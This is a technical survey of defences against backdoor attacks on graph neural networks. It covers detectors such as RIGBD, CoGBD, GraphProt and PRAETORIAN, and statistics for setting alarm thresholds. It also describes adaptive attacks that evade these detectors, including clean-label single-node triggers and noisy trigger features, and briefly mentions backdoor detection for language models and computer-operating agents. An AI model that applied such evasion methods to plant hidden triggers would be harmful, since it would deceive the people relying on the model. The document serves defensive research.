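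| Attack | Recall | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 84.9% | 90.3% | 75.34% | 0.01% |
| UGBA | 95.6% | 96.3% | 98.82% | 0.01% |
| DPGBA | 90.5% | 93.9% | 95.63% | 0.00% |

For DPGBA, these figures mean that RIGBD found about 511 of the 565 poisoned nodes and wrongly flagged about 33 clean ones. This result is notable because DPGBA uses in-distribution triggers.

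The last column is a poor measure of detection, however. With only two runs and a drop probability of 0.1, recall was 17.4%, yet attack success after retraining was only 1.86%. When the group deleted the flagged nodes and trained a model normally, attack success was about 80%. Much of the protection comes from teaching the new model to resist the triggers it has seen, which also works on similar triggers that the detector missed.

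*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) describes RIGBD's performance as state of the art, but a later re-test in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* found an average attack success rate of 55.4% after RIGBD was applied, compared with near zero in the original paper. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* criticises existing graph defences more generally for often removing many clean nodes or leaving some of the trigger's effect in place.

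### What a query-only version would keep

A customer with only query access cannot run RIGBD. Training the scoring model requires the training graph, and the customer cannot make a supplier's model ignore each node's own features. The threshold rule depends on training labels, which a newly submitted node does not have. The customer also cannot retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to the training phase and leave defence at prediction time to future work.

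The customer could still make the basic measurement by creating 20 copies of a submitted graph with random edges removed, querying the model on the original and each copy, and adding up the divergences between the original's prediction and each copy's. A calibration set would provide the threshold. This only works if the service accepts graphs that the customer has edited, which is plausible for a transaction graph but not for a social network that the supplier holds. None of the studies discussed here tests this version, so its performance can only be inferred.

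Predicted labels alone might be enough to detect simple triggers. Suppose a clean node's label changes in 5% of runs, and the customer raises an alarm when a node's label changes in at least five of 20 runs. The false-positive rate is then 0.26%. If detaching the trigger always changes the label, the test detects a trigger with one edge over 99% of the time, a trigger with three edges about 24% of the time, and a trigger with five edges about 2% of the time.

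The 5% figure is an assumption, and the rate would vary between nodes. The predicted label of a clean node near the boundary between two classes may change in half the runs. The deployed model also uses each node's own features, which brings back the shift that RIGBD was designed to remove. The customer would therefore need to compare each node with clean nodes that have a similar number of links and similar confidence.

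### Few neighbours, or dissimilar ones

A node with two neighbours can lose half its information when one edge is removed, and the resulting change in its prediction might look like the effect of a trigger. The problem should be worse in heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes often belong to different classes, because the remaining neighbours may favour a different class. Zhang and colleagues used ten runs to compare the average scores of clean nodes with few links and nodes poisoned by UGBA.

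| Dataset | Clean, 1 link | Clean, 2 links | Clean, 3 links | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12.70 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Wisconsin (heterophilic) | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 6.08 |
| Texas (heterophilic) | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 4.10 |
| Flickr (heterophilic) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.56 |

On Cora, another citation network, poisoned nodes score about 19 times as high as clean nodes with two links, but on Texas the ratio is less than three. Heterophily alone doesn't explain the difference, since the gap on Flickr is very wide. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many clean nodes score as high as poisoned ones.

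Clean nodes with one link score lower than those with two, probably because RIGBD restores a node's edges when all of them disappear. A node with only one link therefore always keeps its neighbour. The same rule makes some triggers harder to remove. If a poisoned node has one genuine neighbour and one trigger edge, only a quarter of runs at $\beta = 0.5$ remove the trigger and keep the neighbour. That gives an expected five revealing runs in 20, whereas the third theorem gives ten. If the trigger is the node's only neighbour, no run removes it.

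With 20 nodes poisoned by DPGBA, recall was 90% on Wisconsin, 80% on Texas and 70% on Cornell, a third small heterophilic dataset. Precision on Texas was 70%, so RIGBD found 16 of the 20 poisoned nodes and also flagged about seven clean ones. Attack success after retraining was below 4% on all three datasets.

### Triggers in node features

An attacker can also put the trigger in a node's own features and leave every edge unchanged, as SPEAR does. Removing edges cannot disconnect this trigger, and Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* that predictions for SPEAR's poisoned nodes changed no more than those for clean ones. RIGBD's scoring model is particularly unsuited to detecting such triggers because it ignores a node's own features except where they return through its neighbours.

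Pan and colleagues propose a defence called CoGBD, which gives up on perturbing the input. It uses feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \mathrm{sim}\left(x_v,\ \mathrm{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\right)$$

A paper whose keywords are similar to those of the papers it cites has high feature-based homophily. A trigger in the paper's features should lower its homophily, and so should a trigger node with unusual features connected to it. Pan and colleagues present a theorem stating that, for any effective backdoor attack, poisoned nodes have lower homophily on average than clean ones. The averages can still be very close, as the SPEAR results show.

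| | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily, clean nodes | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.320 | 0.814 |
| Homophily, poisoned nodes | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |
| Attack success, no defence | 97.27% | 92.84% | 100.00% | 96.56% |
| Attack success, RIGBD | 62.28% | 89.95% | 99.99% | 96.61% |
| Attack success, CoGBD | 0.00% | 7.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

RIGBD made almost no difference on three of the four datasets. In the same study, it did much better against triggers made of extra nodes, where attack success was at most 13.21%.

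CoGBD does not put a threshold on homophily directly. It trains a second network to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features of its neighbours $m_i$ from the surrounding graph. With $\hat{x}_i$ and $\hat{m}_i$ as the reconstructions, the test statistic is

$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + a\,\lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i\rVert^2 + b\,\lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i\rVert^2$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the three errors, and the last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. Most nodes are clean, so the network mainly learns normal patterns and should reconstruct poisoned nodes badly. CoGBD flags the nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes, and trains a classifier that gives less weight to suspicious labels.

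On OGB-arxiv, the defence flagged all the nodes poisoned by SPEAR, 91% of those poisoned by UGBA and 86% of those poisoned by DPGBA. Homophily less clearly explains the result on feature triggers. When Pan and colleagues removed the last term of the formula, attack success stayed at 0.00% under SPEAR but rose to 79% under DPGBA. On Flickr, the defence worked even though the average homophily of clean and poisoned nodes differed by only 0.01. The other two errors, or the retraining, must account for some of its success.

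The recall figures also depend on a generous cutoff. By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, whether or not the graph contains a backdoor. On the training part of OGB-arxiv, which has about 135,000 nodes, it flags roughly 4,060. At most 565 of these are poisoned in the SPEAR experiment, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes are clean. On Cora, the same cutoff flags only about 69 nodes, too few to include all 160 nodes in a backdoor with 40 poisoned nodes and three trigger nodes for each.

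## Comparing predictions on different parts of a graph

Dropping random edges exposes a trigger only if enough of its connections are removed in the same run. A defender can also cut the graph into small pieces and classify each one separately. If a backdoored model labels a fake account "genuine" because of a five-node trigger, pieces without those nodes should be labeled "fake". This works if the trigger is a small part of the graph but determines the prediction, and if most pieces contain some evidence for the correct label.

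### Voting over subgraphs

*GraphProt*, the black-box defence for graph classification, first filters the submitted graph. It divides the nodes into two groups by their connections, then divides them again by their features. It treats the smaller group as suspect each time and removes the nodes that are in both. Clean graphs have smaller groups too, so the filter can also remove harmless nodes.

Next it draws five subgraphs, each with about a fifth of the remaining nodes and any edges between them. One version picks the nodes at random. Another splits the graph into clusters and takes one node from each, so the sample covers the whole graph. The last version adds feature masking, which sets a random fifth of the features to zero. The model classifies all five subgraphs, and the most common label is the final prediction.

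For example, suppose a molecule has 16 atoms, five of which belong to the trigger, and each subgraph contains three atoms. A random subgraph has no trigger atoms 29% of the time and exactly one 49% of the time. If the trigger needs at least two of its atoms to work, it works in 21% of subgraphs and controls the majority in a vote of five subgraphs only 7% of the time. A trigger of eight atoms would work in half the subgraphs and control the majority half the time. This fits the results on AIDS, a dataset of molecules averaging 16 atoms, where attack success rose sharply once the trigger reached about eight nodes.

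The main tests cover three sets of chemical compounds (AIDS, DHFR and NCI1), two of proteins (ENZYMES and PROTEINS) and the collaboration networks in COLLAB. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for five-node GTA triggers on a graph convolutional network:

| | AIDS | ENZYMES | DHFR | NCI1 | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no defence | 99.8 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 74.4 | 94.4 |
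| Model without a backdoor | 16.5 | 20.4 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 10.3 |
| Randomised smoothing | 40.5 | 42.3 | 52.5 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Vote, random nodes | 19.5 | 27.1 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Vote, one node per cluster | 14.2 | 14.3 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 17.4 |
| Vote, clusters and masked features | 5.8 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 19.1 |

The second row matters because GTA's triggers fool even a clean model some of the time. The cluster version of the vote brought attack success down to roughly that level. Its accuracy on clean graphs was 1.9 to 5.1 percentage points below that of a model without a backdoor. Two other attacks still succeeded 9.4% to 17.8% of the time against it: the random subgraphs of Zhang and colleagues, and Motif-Backdoor, which uses small patterns that resemble natural ones.

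Randomised smoothing, an older related method, adds random noise to many copies of the graph and combines the predictions. In these tests it reduced clean accuracy less than voting over subgraphs did, but it stopped fewer attacks. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* cites other evaluations in which smoothing lowered clean accuracy against GTA, and subsampling during training failed against TRAP, an attack that tailors its changes to each graph. BloGBaD, the 2024 defence that has "black-box" in its title but needs more than query access, also looks for triggers by clustering.

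### What the certificate guarantees

The random version of the vote comes with a certificate, a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change the outcome. Suppose the graph has $n$ nodes, each subgraph consists of $s$ random draws with replacement, and a trigger alters $r$ existing nodes. A subgraph that misses all $r$ nodes is the same with or without the trigger, and this happens with probability $(1 - r/n)^s$. The trigger can therefore change at most the remaining share of votes. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that a random subgraph votes for the leading class and the runner-up, the leader is safe when

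$$p_A - p_B > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{s}\right]$$

This leaves out small rounding terms. The condition does not depend on the trigger's shape or target class, or on how the attacker trained the model. If a submitted graph passes, the vote would also have been the same before anyone altered up to $r$ of its nodes.

The condition is strict, however. With 16 nodes and three draws, the leader needs a margin of 0.35 to be safe from a one-node trigger, 0.66 for two nodes and 0.93 for three. Four nodes would require an impossible margin above 1. Larger graphs don't help if the subgraphs grow in proportion; at a sampling rate of one fifth, the limit is still three nodes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the five-node triggers in the experiments, although the vote usually defeats them.

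An operator also has to estimate the two probabilities from a sample of votes. Even if all five subgraphs agree, the operator can be 95% confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.55, which is too low to certify anything. *GraphProt* used 1,000 subgraphs per graph for its certification tests. The best certified accuracy was 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, while the measured accuracy on triggered graphs was 56.4% and 40.3%. The theorem assumes that the subgraphs come from the whole graph, so it does not cover the filter, whose choices a trigger could influence. It also guarantees only that the vote stays the same, so a wrong answer on the clean graph would stay wrong.

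### Turning the votes into an alarm

The vote alone does not detect triggers, but one more query, on the full graph, would make detection possible. The test statistic could be the number of subgraphs whose predicted label differs from that of the full graph.

Suppose the prediction on each subgraph differs from the original prediction 15% of the time for a clean graph and 75% of the time for a triggered graph. If the operator raises an alarm when at least three of five subgraph predictions differ, the false-positive rate is 2.7% and the power is 90%. With two classes, this is the same as raising an alarm whenever the majority vote of the subgraphs differs from the original prediction.

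As with dropped edges, borderline cases cause more false alarms. If one clean graph in ten has subgraphs that disagree half the time, the overall false-positive rate rises to 7.4%. Using 20 subgraphs and raising an alarm at 12 disagreements would reduce that rate to 2.5%, with 96% power.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. On COLLAB, the cluster version of the vote reduced attack success from 94.4% to 17.4%, so it must have changed the prediction for at least 77% of triggered graphs. It also lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points compared with the undefended backdoored model, so at least 3.2% of clean graphs would have set off a false alarm. The true rate could be higher, since changes that correct a mistake or replace one wrong label with another would also set off alarms without lowering accuracy.

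### Finding the part that decides the prediction

Predictions on random subgraphs show that some part of the graph affects the prediction, but not which part. Explanation methods for GNNs are meant to find that part by scoring each edge or node for its influence on the prediction. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, used such scores for what they present as the first backdoor detection method for GNNs.

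Their detector selects the most important edges and measures two changes in the probability of the predicted class. Fidelity is the drop when those edges are removed, and infidelity is the drop when only those edges are kept. The test statistic, called the explainability score, is fidelity minus infidelity. Suppose a triggered graph has a probability of 0.95 for the target class. If removing the important edges lowers it to 0.15 and keeping only those edges lowers it to 0.93, the score is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. For a clean graph, the probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.70 without the important edges and to 0.65 with only those edges, for a score of 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05.

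The detector flags a graph if its score exceeds the highest score in a set of clean graphs. It then deletes the important edges from the flagged graph and classifies it again. In one test on MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, this cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 5%. Most of the triggers it missed were in sparse graphs, where every edge matters to the prediction, as Jiang and Li note.

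This is input-level detection. Measuring the two drops in probability requires only queries to the model, but the explanation method that finds the important edges uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. An operator would need the model itself or a service that returns gradients.

*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* found that explanations often fail to isolate the trigger. On one set of graphs, the part the explanation selected included all the trigger nodes but left out most of their edges, and on another it mixed trigger nodes with clean ones. The paper's method therefore combines seven metrics. Two come from the model's predictions, namely its confidence on the selected part and a version of the explainability score. Three describe the graph's shape, such as how densely the selected nodes are connected. The remaining two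 measure how early and how far the explanation method's error falls during its search. An easily learned trigger should make this search quick.

A metric marks a graph as suspicious if its value is below the 25th percentile for clean graphs, or above the 75th for metrics where high values are suspicious. The recommended rule flags a graph when at least two metrics mark it as suspicious. The purpose is to find poisoned training graphs, so the defender needs the training graphs, the model and a separate clean set. XGBD, a detector by Guan and colleagues, flags a graph if the model can reproduce its label almost perfectly from the selected part alone. The next table shows average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

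| Attack | Seven metrics, at least two | Jiang and Li's score | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.786 | 0.537 | 0.608 |
| Random subgraph, labels unchanged | 0.779 | 0.506 | 0.571 |
| Natural-looking motif | 0.707 | 0.286 | 0.193 |
| TRAP | 0.790 | 0.617 | 0.450 |
| Trigger at unimportant nodes | 0.797 | 0.569 | 0.741 |
| Adaptive | 0.723 | 0.569 | 0.392 |

The adaptive attack, designed to defeat this detector, adds edges that the explanation method rates as unimportant, but it lowered the detector's F1 score only slightly. The edges also had to work as a trigger, and the attack's success rate was 61%, compared with 66% for random subgraphs. However, the attack targets one explanation method and doesn't directly optimise against all seven metrics.

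The F1 scores probably overstate how well all three detectors work. When the rule required all seven metrics to count against a graph, it flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy on random-subgraph attacks was 53%. A detector that flags nothing classifies only the clean graphs correctly, so nearly half the graphs in the evaluation must have been poisoned. For attacks that left the labels unchanged, the same reasoning implies that almost 90% were poisoned. Taken at face value, the averages for random subgraphs imply that the two-metric rule flagged about one clean graph in six. That rate would overwhelm an operator who expects triggers to be rare with false alarms.

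*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does not need clean examples. The defender has the full training graph but doesn't know which nodes are poisoned or which class is the target. DShield trains one model with the labels and another without them. In an attack that changes labels, a poisoned node has the target class's label but still resembles its original class, so the two models represent it differently. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned nodes belong to the target class and are correctly labelled, so DShield looks for nodes where the model trained with labels relies too heavily on a few features. It clusters the nodes by these differences, removes the suspicious ones and trains a new model.

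On Cora, DShield reduced attack success to 1.33%, compared with 54.47% for the next-best defence, and accuracy on normal nodes was 82.15%. Yu and colleagues also report that five adaptive attacks failed to evade the method. The owner of a training graph can use DShield to clean it, but a customer with only query access cannot.

### PRAETORIAN's argument

Attackers can change a trigger's shape, features and position, so a detector built around any of these may soon become obsolete. PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, looks for something that every effective trigger should have. The argument runs as follows:

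1. A trigger that reliably changes a node's prediction must have a substantial effect on the model's output.
2. That effect is the sum of what each trigger node does alone and what the nodes do only in combination.
3. At least one of these two parts must therefore be at least half as large as the minimum total effect.
4. One measurable score reveals strong individual effects, and another reveals strong joint effects.
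5. An effective trigger must therefore stand out on at least one score.

Suppose a trigger has two nodes. Either one alone raises the model's score for the target class by 1, but together they raise it by 6. Their individual effects add up to 2, and the remaining 4 is their joint effect. The attacker can shift influence between the individual effects and the joint effect, but if the total is 6, either the sum of the individual effects or the joint effect must be at least 3.

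The score for individual effects is called external influence. PRAETORIAN hides the features of node $i$ and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_j, \bar{p}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(p_j, \bar{p}_j)\right]$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ are the class probabilities of neighbour $j$ before and after, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of the KL divergence. The score for joint effects, internal correlation, is high when a second network can reconstruct a node's hidden features from its surroundings with low error. The reasoning is that trigger nodes form a distinctive pattern, so a missing node can be predicted from the rest of the trigger.

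PRAETORIAN combines the scores, looks for a gap between a large group of low-scoring nodes and a small group of high-scoring ones, and flags the small group. If there is no clear gap, it flags nothing. It then trains a new model to stop associating the flagged nodes with the target class. All of these steps require the training graph.

The main tests used four standard attacks on Cora, PubMed, OGB-arxiv and Flickr. Average attack success fell from 85.01% to 0.55%, and clean accuracy was 0.62 points below that of a model trained on clean data. PRAETORIAN found 94.57% of the poisoned training nodes with a precision of 98.52%. But as with RIGBD, much of the protection came from retraining. Deleting the flagged nodes and training a model normally only reduced average attack success to 66.07%.

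The results on OGB-arxiv show why it needs both scores. This is the share of poisoned nodes it found with each:

| Attack | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 99.91% | 0% | 99.91% |
| GTA | 0% | 88.67% | 88.85% |
| UGBA | 90.97% | 0% | 90.97% |
| DPGBA | 86.55% | 0% | 86.55% |

A defender can't choose the right score in advance by identifying the attack. On PubMed, internal correlation found 19% of the nodes poisoned by UGBA, while external influence found 92%.

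### Testing the premises

The second of the five steps is true by definition, and the third follows by simple arithmetic. The argument depends mainly on the first and fourth. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* assumes the first without proving it, and describes the two scores as practical substitutes for quantities that would take too long to compute.

The claim that a trigger has a large effect is reasonable for the attack itself, but PRAETORIAN measures effects on the training graph. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned training nodes already belong to the target class, so hiding the trigger may hardly change their predictions, even though the same trigger could later change the prediction for a node from another class.

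One of the five adaptive attacks exploits this by combining clean labels with single-node triggers, which have no joint effects to detect. In a version based on DPGBA, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes, and attack success fell from 53.74% to 18.09%, the highest rate remaining after the defence in this set of tests. The restrictions also made the attack much weaker even before the defence was applied, which supports the idea that an attack must lose some effectiveness to evade both scores.

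Joint effects and internal correlation are also only loosely linked. Joint effects concern how the model responds to several nodes together, while the score measures how easily another network can predict a node's features. Nodes with random features could therefore affect the model jointly and still be hard to reconstruct. Another adaptive attack tests this by adding heavy noise to the trigger's features. To exceed 80% success on Cora, it needed so many poisoned nodes or such large triggers that clean accuracy fell by at least ten points. On PubMed, clean accuracy fell by as little as about two points at a similar success rate, so the accuracy lost by evading detection depends heavily on the dataset. Simple checks on the number of links per node might still reveal the large triggers.

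Of the remaining three adaptive attacks, one optimised its triggers against the defence, one used weaker triggers in training than at test time, and one targeted several classes at once. PRAETORIAN reduced each attack's success rate to below 3%.

Even if every premise held, the argument would only show that triggers score highly, and clean nodes could score highly too. The group acknowledges that PRAETORIAN could wrongly flag well-connected hubs and nodes from minority groups, then train the new model to avoid what may be their correct label.

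### Honest motifs, scattered triggers and tiny subgraphs

False alarms are a problem for any method that treats a small, decisive part of a graph as suspicious. A nitro group attached to an aromatic ring is a well-known cause of mutations. A good classifier may base its prediction on those few atoms, and removing them should change the prediction. Most small subgraphs of such a molecule would lack the nitro group, so the classifier's predictions on them would disagree with its correct prediction for the whole molecule. Similarly, one payment to a known criminal may be the best evidence of money laundering in an otherwise ordinary transaction graph.

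Jiang and Li argue that clean predictions usually rest on many features, much as a cat is still recognisable with its ears covered. In one of their tests on the AIDS dataset, the defence reduced clean accuracy by only four points. Yu and colleagues object to this kind of assumption in their criticism of XGBD, noting that GNNs also use small subgraphs to classify normal nodes. Who is right probably depends on the task. Including enough legitimate motifs in the calibration set would raise the alarm threshold, but triggers with a similar influence could then go undetected. Deleting the important edges automatically is particularly risky, because after a false alarm it could remove the evidence for a correct prediction.

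Voting over subgraphs of random nodes doesn't require the trigger to be in one place. If each subgraph contains a fifth of the nodes, it includes any given edge only about 4% of the time, because both ends of the edge must be in the sample. A subgraph would therefore rarely contain the whole of a trigger made of scattered edges. A trigger spread across node features is harder to remove. If the attacker slightly changes every node's features, every subgraph carries part of the trigger. All the subgraphs may then be classified as the target class, and the count of disagreements would be zero. Masking a fifth of the features might weaken such a trigger, but *GraphProt* reports no test of one.

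Small subgraphs may also contain too little information to classify. The average AIDS molecule has about 16 atoms and 16 bonds, so a random sample of three atoms contains only 0.4 bonds on average, and most samples contain none. Yet the random version of the vote had a clean accuracy only 4.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor, which suggests that atom types provide most of the information needed for classification. This result may not hold for tasks where the arrangement of the edges matters, such as finding accounts that pass money in a circle.

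Such tasks would need larger subgraphs, which also contain more of the trigger. If each subgraph has eight of a molecule's 16 atoms, 86% of subgraphs contain at least two atoms from a five-atom trigger, compared with 21% if each subgraph has three atoms. In the certification tests, accuracy on triggered graphs was highest when the subgraphs contained about 20% of the nodes, and fell towards zero as that share approached 60%.

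## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

The tests on altered copies and subgraphs give each input a score, and the operator must choose the score above which to raise an alarm. RIGBD takes its threshold from training labels, which a customer with only query access doesn't have. With a calibration set, the customer can instead choose a false-positive rate in advance.

### From a score to a p-value

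The conformal p-value ranks the new input's score among the scores of $n$ clean inputs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \left|\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}\right|}{n+1}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of calibration input $i$, and higher scores are more suspicious. Suppose a bank has 99 transaction graphs that its investigators have cleared. It scores each graph by deleting edges at random and adding up how far the prediction moves. A new graph scores 3.1, and two of the 99 cleared graphs score at least that high, so $p = (1+2)/(99+1) = 0.03$. The bank would raise an alarm at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, where the new graph would have to outscore all 99.

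The calculation relies on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 graphs is equally probable. If the new graph is clean and exchangeable with the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 3% chance of being among the top three. An alarm rule of $p \le \alpha$ therefore has a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ for any model and scoring method.

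The guarantee on false alarms does not extend to power, the share of triggered graphs that the rule flags. If the bank replaced its scores with random numbers, the rule would still flag 1% of clean graphs at the 1% level, but it would flag only 1% of triggered ones.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the false-positive guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the bank might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution if the inputs are independent. With 99 graphs and a 1% target, about 14% of banks would have a true rate above 2%, and 5% would have one above 3%. Even with 1,600 graphs, there is about a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for the bank's own calibration set with, for example, 90% confidence.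 The adjustment reduces power somewhat because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

### Conformal backdoor detectors

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to image and text classifiers in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*. Their null hypothesis is that the input is clean, so the method limits false alarms. They note that proving anything about power requires assumptions about the triggered inputs, whose distribution the defender doesn't know. The score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of 1,000 clean inputs, so the defender needs more than query access to the model.

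The method adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ when it sets the threshold, to protect the operator against an unlucky calibration set. The false-positive rate then stays below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is larger than the margin. With 1,000 clean inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't cover a 1% target, which would require about 18,400 clean inputs. However, the inequality behind the margin is loose. For targets the theorem doesn't cover, the method uses the highest clean score as its threshold. With 1,000 clean inputs, the false-positive rate then exceeds 1% for only about 4 calibration sets in 100,000, as calculated from the beta distribution.

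Xian and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, with STRIP for comparison:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, Xian and colleagues | GTSRB, STRIP | GTSRB, Xian and colleagues |
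|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (square patch) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| WaNet (image warping) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| TaCT (adaptive) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The measured false-positive rates also matched the theory. AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms. When Kou and colleagues tested computer-operating agents, a simple distance score had an AUROC of 0.989 against one attack, but it detected only 53% of triggered steps at a target false-positive rate of 1% and 28% at 0.5%.

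Their own detector, IDEA, also takes "clean" as its null hypothesis. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps overall, but 2.3% in the worst of 20 random splits of the data. It needs at least 200 clean steps to certify a 1% rate, because half are used to fit the score and the other half to set the threshold. With 100 steps, only 50 remain for the threshold, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

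*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, which searches for poisoned image-caption pairs in training data. It first collects the pairs that look most obviously poisoned, then compares each doubtful pair with them. CASCADE reverses the hypotheses by taking as its null hypothesis that the pair is poisoned, and it accepts the pair as clean if the p-value is small. The 5% level therefore limits the share of poisoned pairs accepted as clean, but does not limit false alarms.

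This can be a sensible choice for cleaning training data, where discarding some good examples does little harm. At thresholds that caught every poisoned pair, CASCADE wrongly flagged an average of 5.79% of clean pairs. With the 0.5% poisoning rate in the experiments, only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. The guarantee may also fail, because it requires the less obvious poisoned pairs to be exchangeable with the reference pairs, which CASCADE selected because they were the most obvious.

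### Ten triggers in a million inputs

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, and ten carry a trigger. Its detector has 95% power and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 10 | 9.5 |
| Clean | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each alarm, the service would need more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days to find nine or ten triggers a day.

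The same detector would look excellent in an experiment where half the inputs are triggered, because 99% of its alarms would be correct. Published false-positive rates are also often higher than 1%. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for language models that measures how often a large model accepts text drafted by a small clean one. At a 95% detection rate, its false-positive rate was between 3.3% and 9.7%, depending on the attack. On a million clean inputs a day, those rates would produce 33,000 to 97,000 false alarms, though the paper calls the burden of false alarms manageable.

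For half the alarms to be real at 95% power, the service would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000. A second test on the flagged inputs could help. If it also had 95% power and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 100 false alarms and nine real ones would remain. But independence is unlikely, because the clean inputs that set off one test are often unusual in ways that affect another. IDEA's second stage flagged about one in seven of the clean steps that had passed the first, although it flagged fewer than one in 100 clean steps overall.

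### Limiting the share of false alarms

An operator with limited staff may care more about the proportion of alarms that are false than about the proportion of clean inputs that cause them. The false-discovery rate is the expected value of that first proportion, counting it as zero when there are no alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

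$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose a bank tests 200 graphs with $q = 10\%$. The limits for the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020. If those p-values are 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0014 and 0.0060, and no later one meets its limit, the bank flags three graphs. The second p-value is above its limit, but the bank still flags that graph because the third p-value meets its limit.

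These limits become very small when there are many inputs and few triggers. To flag ten inputs out of a million at $q = 10\%$, the service needs ten p-values of at most $10 \times 0.1 / 1{,}000{,}000$, or one in a million. The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the service would need 999,999 clean calibration inputs, and each of the ten flagged inputs would have to outscore them all. On average, about one of the day's clean inputs would also do so by chance, so roughly a tenth of the alarms would be false.

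The service could run fewer tests, for instance by checking only the 10,000 inputs from new senders. Flagging ten of those would require p-values of 0.0001 and 9,999 calibration inputs, which would also have to come from new senders. The service would miss any triggers from established senders.

P-values that share a calibration set are not independent, because a set with unusually low scores lowers all of them. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, can give too many false alarms. When there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, and large numbers of both, a test set to a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

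A valid false-discovery rate is only an average over repeated days. On a day without triggers, every alarm is false, and a 10% rate means the service may raise alarms on up to one such day in ten. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, also warn against choosing the level after seeing the results. An operator who finds too few alarms at 5% and switches to 10% loses the guarantee. The paper's method gives an upper bound on the actual proportion of false alarms. With a probability such as 90%, the bound holds for all thresholds at once, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

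### Exchangeability on graphs

Exchangeability is easiest to justify when each input is a separate graph. *On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that it holds if the calibration and test graphs are independent samples from the same distribution. A bank that calibrated its detector on domestic payments would break this condition if it expanded abroad and used the detector on foreign payments.

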